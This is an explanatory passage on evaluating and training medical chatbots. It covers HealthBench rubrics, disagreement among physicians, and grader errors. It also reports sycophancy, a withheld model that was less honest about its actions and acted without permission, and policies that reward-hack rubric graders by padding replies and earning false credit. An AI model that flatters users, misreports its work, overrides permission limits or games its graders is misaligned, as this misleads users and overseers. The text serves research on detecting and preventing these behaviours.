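In the invented example, the flattering answer wins at a weight of 0.5. A penalty of 0.3 for flattery would raise that threshold to 1.25, but the penalty works only on flattery that the grader recognises. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, its test would miss the same subtle cases. Outside evidence is therefore useful. A Stanford psychiatrist who helped to compare the models told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues but could not pick up harmful patterns over longer conversations.

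OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further work that October with more than 170 mental health experts, which led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also created a test for emotional reliance.

Sycophancy can be much more common on some topics than the average suggests, and not only in OpenAI's models. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people who asked the company's chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

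Meanwhile, some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took their liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let people choose a friendlier tone. This was reasonable, since an answer can be warm and still tell someone that their business plan is poor. But commercial pressure was also growing. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects. OpenAI had added safeguards against the harm from user ratings but intended to keep using the ratings.

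The strongest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch dates from September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but less honest about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI had names for both faults, and the model had performed poorly on its alignment tests, so the case is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a model that merely felt off to testers.

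## HealthBench: doctors' checklists and how far doctors agree on them

Unlike a thumbs-up, a rubric gives the reasons for a judgement. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of chatbots' health advice that uses 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. The chatbot writes the next reply in the conversation, and a grader, usually another language model, scores it against the rubric.

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test. The project took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar test in Chinese.

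### How a rubric adds up

Each criterion describes one thing a reply might do and is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. The doctors gave positive points to things a reply should do and negative points to mistakes. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces four criteria for a conversation about a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly. The patient has received clotting factor, but a joint is still bleeding and their blood pressure is falling.

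| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help "within the first 1–2 sentences" | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 |
| Recommends more clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 |

The score for a reply is

score = points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points

The reply that Ravichandran and colleagues tested mentioned fluids, but it gave no dose and did not tell the user to call for help. On these four criteria alone, it scores (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12. If it had opened by telling the user to call the intensive-care team, it would have scored (7 + 10) / 25 = 0.68. That sentence makes a difference of 20 points, because including it earns 10 points and omitting it loses 10. The first criterion also covers where in the reply the warning appears, which the rubric in the earlier heartburn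 example left out.

The doctors set each item's points by judgement, as Victor Yu set MYCIN's certainty factors. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one item outweighs another, and proposes a rival test that takes its criteria from clinical guidelines.

### Agreeing on the criteria

Most criteria apply to only one conversation. The other 34, called consensus criteria, cover general behaviour such as referring emergencies promptly or asking for missing details. AI News' *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate AI in Healthcare* explains that OpenAI kept a consensus criterion for a conversation only if most of the doctors who reviewed it thought the criterion was appropriate there. In total, 3,671 conversations have at least one consensus criterion.

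Some of the conversation-specific criteria contradict each other. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, and more than a third of the problems they corrected during checking came from the original rubrics. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. Another deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradictions to several doctors writing criteria for the same conversation without reconciling them. MYCIN's team had given that reconciling job to its "czar".

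Other criteria were right only in one country. For a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a criterion worth 9 points required replies to give Brazil's emergency numbers. Eighteen models answered a Japanese version three times each, and none of the 54 replies met the criterion. 48 of the same replies met it after Hisada and colleagues changed the required number to Japan's 119.

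OpenAI's newer test, *HealthBench Professional* (April 2026), covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. This should remove many contradictions, but doctors who agree on a rubric may still disagree about whether a reply meets it. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the test has 525 cases and adjusts scores for reply length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access.

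### Where the disagreement lies

OpenAI published 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on whether chatbots' replies met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these verdicts, counting each pairing of a reply and a criterion as one case. This gives 29,511 cases, 94% of which had exactly two graders. The doctors chose "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. These rates correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

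To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of all the verdicts is about 0.18. Their statistical model treats each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + doctor's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

It then estimates how much of the variance each part contributes.

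| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of a variance gives the size of a typical effect. A typical doctor chooses "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than average, and a typical criterion shifts the rate by about 17 points.

Part of the remainder comes from differences between replies, though Borgohain and Mariathas describe all of it as noise. If one reply mentions an ambulance and another doesn't, two doctors may agree on both verdicts, but the difference between the replies still ends up in the remainder because the model has no term for the reply. The disagreement rate gives a rough split. Two matching verdicts have a variance of 0 and two opposite ones have a variance of 0.5, so disagreement on 22% of cases contributes about 0.11 of the total variance of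 0.18. After subtracting the part due to leniency, disagreement accounts for about 59 of the 82 percentage points in the remainder, and differences between replies account for the other 23.

That is still a lot of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas sort it using terms from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is differences in how harsh or lenient judges are in general. Pattern noise is differences in how judges react to particular cases, and occasion noise is differences in how the same judge would decide the same case on different days.

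Suppose a chatbot tells the man with heartburn to "get checked soon, and today if it gets worse", and the criterion is "recommends urgent assessment". One doctor decides that the reply meets the criterion and another decides that it doesn't. On a reply about a child's fever, the first doctor may be the stricter of the two. Neither is stricter overall, so removing strict graders would not reduce the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the verdicts of seven doctors with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

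Rewording the criteria also looks unlikely to help. Differences between the criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Criteria that called for value judgements produced more disagreement, but wording and length together explained about 1%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about harsh graders, because nobody tested a rewritten criterion, and comparing the 34 criteria with one another would not reveal any vagueness they all shared. But a rewrite that settled the heartburn case would have to anticipate the phrase "today if it gets worse", and chatbots can produce any number of similar phrases.

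### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often doctors disagreed under different kinds of uncertainty, using labels that physicians had given some of the conversations in a separate exercise. Doctors split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that medicine itself had no clear answer. They split on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased something ambiguously.

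The odds of a split are 0.28/0.72 ≈ 0.39 when information is missing or ambiguous and 0.132/0.868 ≈ 0.15 when there is no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. For purely medical uncertainty the odds ratio is 1.01, so the odds of a split are practically the same as with no uncertainty.

A plausible explanation is that when the evidence is unclear, doctors can agree that it is and that a good reply should say so. When a message omits the patient's age, however, one doctor may imagine a student and another a pensioner, and so judge the same advice differently. The comparison did not control for which criterion doctors were applying, so part of the gap may instead come from criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether a chatbot asked for enough detail.

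Adding the missing facts to the conversations would probably reduce disagreement, but not by much, since these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation. It would also make the test less realistic, because patients do leave things out and a good chatbot has to notice.

### Comparing model graders with doctors

OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1. To compare graders with doctors, OpenAI used a measure called macro F1. For "met" verdicts, F1 is

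F1 = 2 × (cases both judges marked "met") / (2 × cases both marked "met" + cases where they differed)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met. In the earlier example, two doctors agreed on 80 of 100 replies, 70 as "met" and 10 as "not met". The F1 scores are 140/160 = 0.875 for "met" and 20/40 = 0.50 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69.

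Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, about as well as the physicians did against one another. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, on the same 29,511 cases. It scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The newer model did no better than GPT-4.1, probably because the physicians' disagreement limits how well any grader can do on this measure.

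Agreement figures like these don't show that the verdicts are right. Like Goldberg's formulas, a grader that always gave the typical doctor's verdict would outscore real doctors just by being consistent, and it would repeat any mistake that most doctors make. If most doctors skim past the man's mention of the stairs, a grader that notices it will get a lower agreement score.

A model grader's errors can also do more damage than a doctor's, because random slips by many doctors largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, while one model's consistent bias does not. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded answers from gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published a score of 53.0% using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score was 59.9% with Gemma-4-31B as the grader and 69.3% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but stricter on the 34 consensus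 criteria. The physicians' published verdicts cover only the consensus criteria, so the 0.698 is not evidence about most of the criteria Gemma has to apply. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models' average marks differed by up to 17 percentage points on one set of diagnostic cases.

Raw agreement can be even more misleading. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares several graders on 6,853 HealthBench cases. The table shows how often each grader matched the physicians' verdicts. The first column covers only cases where the physicians agreed with each other.

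| Grader | All agreed cases | When physicians chose "met" | When physicians chose "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

A program that never reads the reply scores higher than GPT-5 in the first column. GPT-5 caught most of the failures but also rejected about 30% of what the physicians had accepted. It may be too strict, or it may have flagged omissions that the physicians missed. Someone would have to reread the disputed replies to find out.

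In Hisada and colleagues' study, two physicians independently judged replies against the Japanese rubrics and agreed on 75.6% of verdicts. A group that included physicians then resolved the disagreements to produce an answer key. All nine model graders matched the key better than the two physicians had matched each other, with F1 scores from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 for the physicians.

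That comparison is unfair to the physicians, because it measures the models against a cleaned-up key but each physician against another fallible physician. When two physicians split on a yes-or-no question, the key must match one of them. If the key also kept the verdicts they agreed on, the average physician matched it on 75.6 + 24.4/2 = 87.8% of verdicts, slightly better than the best model. But this figure favours the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the key. A fair test would use the key to grade a third physician who had no part in making it.

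### A parallel study in China

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba built ClinConsensus from 2,500 cases in Chinese, each with 30 criteria of equal weight. Two separate groups of doctors graded replies from 11 models to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 verdicts per group. One group had 90 doctors, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly more senior. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772.

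The Chinese doctors may not have agreed more often than HealthBench's, even though their macro F1 is much higher than HealthBench's 0.672. For the same rate of agreement, macro F1 is lower when one verdict is much more common, as "met" is in HealthBench. In the Chinese data the two verdicts were nearly balanced, so macro F1 roughly equals raw agreement. The Chinese groups therefore disagreed on about 23% of verdicts, while doctors split on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench and 24.4% in the Japanese study.

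Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the variance decomposition, so their study is not a strict replication. They found that agreement varied with the model that wrote the reply, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2, although the cases and criteria were the same. The replies with low agreement were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This fits the view that doctors disagree about how a particular reply relates to a particular criterion. But the number of doctors also varied by model, so differences between graders may explain part of the range.

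The model graders' verdicts again differed from the doctors'. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of doctors. Zheng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on doctors' verdicts, which raised its average macro F1 against the two groups from 0.777 to 0.826. GPT-5.1 scored 0.759. The training presumably also made Qwen3-8B better at predicting the doctors' mistaken verdicts.

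Doctors' own answers score surprisingly low on both checklists. In China, physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians found that the answers met an average of about 10 of the 30 criteria. On HealthBench, Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians working without AI. These scores are weak evidence that doctors give bad advice. Completeness is the largest category in HealthBench, with 39% of the criteria, and a busy doctor probably leaves out many points they would agree with if they saw them on a list.

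Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average as a threshold, so a reply scores zero until it meets 10 criteria. A reply that meets s criteria scores (s − 9)/21, or zero if that is negative. For example, a reply that meets 20 criteria scores 11/21 ≈ 52%. The threshold stops a chatbot from getting credit for a few scattered points. But all the criteria have equal weight, so a reply can still pass while missing the most important one.

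### Noise or information

OpenAI's paper on HealthBench called disagreement "inherent in the exercise". Developers still have to decide whether to average it away as noise or keep it as information. Suppose eight of ten doctors say a reply meets a criterion, and the other two disagree because they work three hours from the nearest hospital and think the reply should have told the patient to leave at once. Recording only "met" would leave out a medical reason that matters to some patients.

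Some evidence supports the first reading. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had clinicians choose the better of two medical answers, and pairs of clinicians agreed with a kappa of only 0.22. A clinician's agreement with the most common choice among the others was higher, at 0.31, as one would expect if combining several opinions cancels some of the noise.

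The effect of missing information supports the second reading, because disagreement between doctors can show that a conversation needs another fact. The results don't support the idea that doctors disagree mainly over unresolved medical debates, since genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The individual doctor had only a small effect, but doctors may still have stable differences in standards. For example, a doctor who is strict about chest pain and relaxed about rashes may look average overall.

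Discarding disputed cases makes an automatic judge seem to agree with clinicians more than it does. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues validated theirs mainly on 576 pairs of answers for which all the clinicians had made the same choice, where its kappa was 0.58. On all 1,325 pairs with at least two reviews, its kappa with the most common choice was 0.36. Both figures are useful, but the second better reflects the cases the judge will face in practice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for agreed and contested cases.

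Keeping every doctor's verdict is the better default while nobody knows how much of the disagreement is noise, because developers can average the verdicts later but can't recover them from an average. HealthBench's data don't show how much is noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. To find out, physicians could grade 400 conversations a second time, which would take only about 100 hours if each took the 15 minutes that Hisada and colleagues allowed for reviewing a rubric and grading one reply.

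## Training on medical checklists: what models learn to exploit

OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but a rubric can also supply the reward in training. The policy can then gain from any gap in the rubric and any mistake by the grader.

### From points to a reward

Suppose the rubric for the man with heartburn gives a reply 5 points for recommending urgent assessment and 3 for explaining that pain on exertion can come from the heart, and deducts 4 for presenting an antacid as enough. HealthBench divides the reply's total by 8, the maximum possible score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also give credit for each fault a reply avoids, and divide by 12, the sum of all the weights with the minus signs removed.

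| Reply | HealthBench's formula | With credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends urgent assessment only | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 | (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75 |
| Recommends it, but also presents an antacid as enough | (5 − 4)/8 ≈ 0.13 | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 |
| Is empty | 0/8 = 0 | 4/12 ≈ 0.33 |

An empty reply gets a third of the marks under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula because it contains no faults. This matters less for training than it seems to. If P is the positive maximum and N is the total of the possible deductions, then

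score with credit for avoided faults = (P × HealthBench score + N) / (P + N)

Both formulas therefore rank replies to the same question in the same order. The usual training procedure, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the average score for the question and divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels the difference between the formulas. The choice of formula still affects published results. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues started from scored 0.212 on HealthBench with one formula and 0.474 with the other.

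### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, Scale AI, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric, which had 7.5 criteria on average. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses.

One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give, over four hours, to a 65-kilogram man whose blood was dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each type of criterion, the rubric was:

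| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 |
| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | 0.9 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation and then the safer dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 |
| Interprets the acid measurement | 0.3 |

Under the weighted sum, a one-line reply that recommends the safe dose of 150 units would score 1.0/5.3 ≈ 19%. A reply that applies the formula, cites the patient's results and recommends all 780 units, a dangerous dose, would score higher, at 1.7/5.3 ≈ 32%.

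Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and having it choose a single mark from 1 to 10, which allows it to let a dangerous dose decide the mark. This version produced their main result, a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over a grader that marked from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They found the weighted sum easier to interpret but more brittle.

Some of the gain came from the reference answers. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

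| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone provided 7.8 of the 12 points that separate the best method from the worst. GPT-4o-mini also graded both the training and the main HealthBench test, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain the science version's 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers.

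### What a weak grader lets through

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, set out to measure how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using rubrics written by language models. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same replies against the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

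Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader in training | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | New credit the panel rejected, medicine | New credit the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
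| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

GPT-4o-mini's ordinary error rate roughly explains why 39% of its new credit was wrong at the start, even though it agreed with the panel 83% of the time. Before training, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The panel's scores suggest that the original model met about 25 criteria in every 100. GPT-4o-mini would then credit 25 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 28.5 of them, and 10.3 of those, or 36%, would be wrong. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader. During training, the stronger grader's false credit stayed near the level predicted by its ordinary error rate, while GPT-4o-mini's rose well above that level as training favoured the replies it misjudged.

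HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 calculated from physicians' rubrics, followed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the medical policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose throughout, so the researchers would have seen no reason in them to stop training. Policies with two and four times as many parameters showed the same growth in false credit.

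A standard check of the graders would not have predicted this. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored a macro F1 of 76.3, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The gap is small because the replies came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained to get high grades from GPT-4o-mini. For the same reason, the check doesn't establish how reliable the panel is on the trained policy's replies.

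Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They have the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then compare how probable the policy finds those replies with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

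### How graders give false credit

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples below illustrate these errors with medical questions.

| Error | Share | Example of a criterion | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Recommends urgent assessment and explains why | Recommends the assessment without explaining why |
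| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Asks where the patient lives | Notes that guidelines differ between regions |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | States that pain on exertion can come from the heart | States that chest pain has many causes |

The example about where the patient lives is real and comes from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). A patient with a stent asked how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varied by region. The reply gave no schedule and never asked where the patient lived, but the grader gave it credit for asking.

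Mahmoud and colleagues had explicitly told the graders to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that all three are general difficulties in applying a rubric.

Fan and Yoon tested how strongly credit depends on a reply's content. They took 1,000 replies that had received credit, had GPT-5.5 delete whatever fulfilled the criterion, and graded them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. These graders therefore often credit replies that lack the required content. The figures don't measure how often a grader overlooks a deletion, because some of the replies may have been credited in the first place without containing that content.

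A single false credit can reverse the direction of training. Suppose three replies score 0.5 and a fourth deserves 0.4. The average is 0.475, so the fourth is 0.075 below average and training makes it less likely. If false credit raises its score to 0.7, the average becomes 0.55 and the fourth reply is 0.15 above it, so training makes it more likely.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect grader would apply only what is in the rubric. To separate this limitation from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with the original model's replies on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it.

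With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The paper's breakdown by majority vote, which leaves out ties, gives slightly different figures of 86.3% and 82.2%, but the reversal is just as clear. Without the rubric, the judges also rated each reply from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
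| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their general instructions favoured short replies. The researchers told them to count false claims, to rank a shorter, fully accurate reply above a long list with several errors, and to rate conciseness before giving an overall score. Many doctors would probably accept that standard, but the researchers did not ask any which replies they preferred. The 78.4% therefore shows that the trained model did badly by another reasonable standard, which the researchers wrote and the judge models applied. The lower rating for factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because false medical claims are bad by any standard.

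In medicine, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader, compared with 2.26 points with the weak one.

The reversal was much milder on HealthBench. A majority of the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of questions when they had the physicians' rubrics, and the original model on 57% when they didn't. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. This may be partly because physicians' rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults. But the training used rubrics written by models, so these figures can't show what training on the physicians' rubrics would have done.

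### Why long answers win

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from the model-written rubrics by what a grader had to check. Criteria that reward a reply for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench.

For example, a hypothetical rubric with similar proportions might give 90 points for mentioning various facts and 10 for containing no false statements. A short reply makes 10 claims, all true, and earns 30 points for its facts plus the 10 for accuracy, a total of 40. A long reply makes 30 claims, three of them false, and earns 55 points for its facts and none for accuracy, so it wins by 15 points. After its first false statement, a reply loses no more points for others, so adding claims can only raise its score.

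The trained policy changed in this way, with its average reply growing from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of inclusion criteria it met, weighted by points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and are easy to add to any answer.

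For a given question, replies that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with the number of criteria met. Longer replies seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by training a policy on a rebalanced version of the same rubrics.

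More penalties might help, but they are hard to write. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might mislead. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria for common pitfalls from model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models write weak pitfall criteria because anticipating common mistakes often takes human experience.

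### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria and scored all replies to the same question on the same remaining criteria. A tidy summary that gets points for being "well-organized" then raises the score only when that criterion remains, whereas a reply that is better in many ways scores well on almost any selection.

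GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded its answers to questions from other datasets every 20 steps. With the full rubric, the scores Claude gave on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The table shows the scores Claude gave the largest policy, Qwen3-8B.

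| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA (science) | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and it barely changed the best scores. On the science questions, ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored ten points higher than the later average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. On HealthBench-Hard, a medium-sized policy had the biggest gain, 3 points, and the smallest policy gained nothing when the researchers dropped half the criteria.

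Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear formatting and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. Dropout still can't add a criterion that the checklist's author forgot.

### Checking for evidence

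MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, targets false credit more directly. The grader scores each criterion on whether the reply satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. If a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, a reply that mentions regional differences but never asks should therefore get almost no credit.

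The method also revises the rubric between stages of training, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating a rubric and a policy together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Fan and Yoon accept a new wording only if it brings the grader's judgements closer to those of a panel of models and a separate review finds that it keeps the original requirement.

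On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, MetaRubric scored between 2.46 and 3.19 points higher than ordinary GRPO on three models. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, achieved most of that gain without MetaRubric. Compared with Dr. GRPO, MetaRubric scored 0.26 points lower on one model and 0.62 and 0.74 higher on the others. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

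GPT-5.5 judged the answers on HealthBench-Hard. PubMedQA provides firmer evidence because its questions about research abstracts have fixed answers of yes, no or maybe. MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, but it beat the best of the other algorithms by less than 2 points.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric before training begins. One model writes a deliberately bad reply that still gets full marks, a second confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric so that the reply loses marks. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, a rubric checked only whether the reply named Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the system added a criterion.

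The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a model's first draft and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out a bad reply. MYCIN's builders had noticed something similar in doctors, who could explain their reasoning about a particular patient but not in general.

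Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. These comparisons tested general assistance, and none was specifically medical. The method also depends on a model detecting the fault in each bad reply. Almost any model can detect the error in a reply that places Paris in Asia, but one that fails to detect a dangerous dose will not repair a rubric that permits it. A doctor could find the faults instead, which would probably be easier than listing every criterion in advance.

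### Rubrics without physicians

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, model-written rubrics did slightly better than physicians' rubrics only when the model had reference answers to work from. Clinicians had vetted most of the reference answers in HealthBench, so the model-written rubrics still drew on expert knowledge.

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, removed that source as well. For each HealthBench question, the model being trained wrote eight replies. A frozen copy of the original model combined them into a single answer, then wrote at least five yes-or-no criteria describing it. GPT-4o checked each reply against these criteria, and the reply's reward was the share it met. On all three models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, these rubrics worked better than having GPT-4o judge directly whether a reply matched the combined answer, and on two of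 them they worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

This suggests that small models can improve a good deal without new help from doctors, because much of what a good medical answer should cover already appears somewhere in the models' own attempts. It is weaker evidence that physicians' rubrics add nothing. The researchers needed those rubrics to score the final test, and GPT-4o graded answers in both training and testing, so undeserved credit may have raised both methods' scores.

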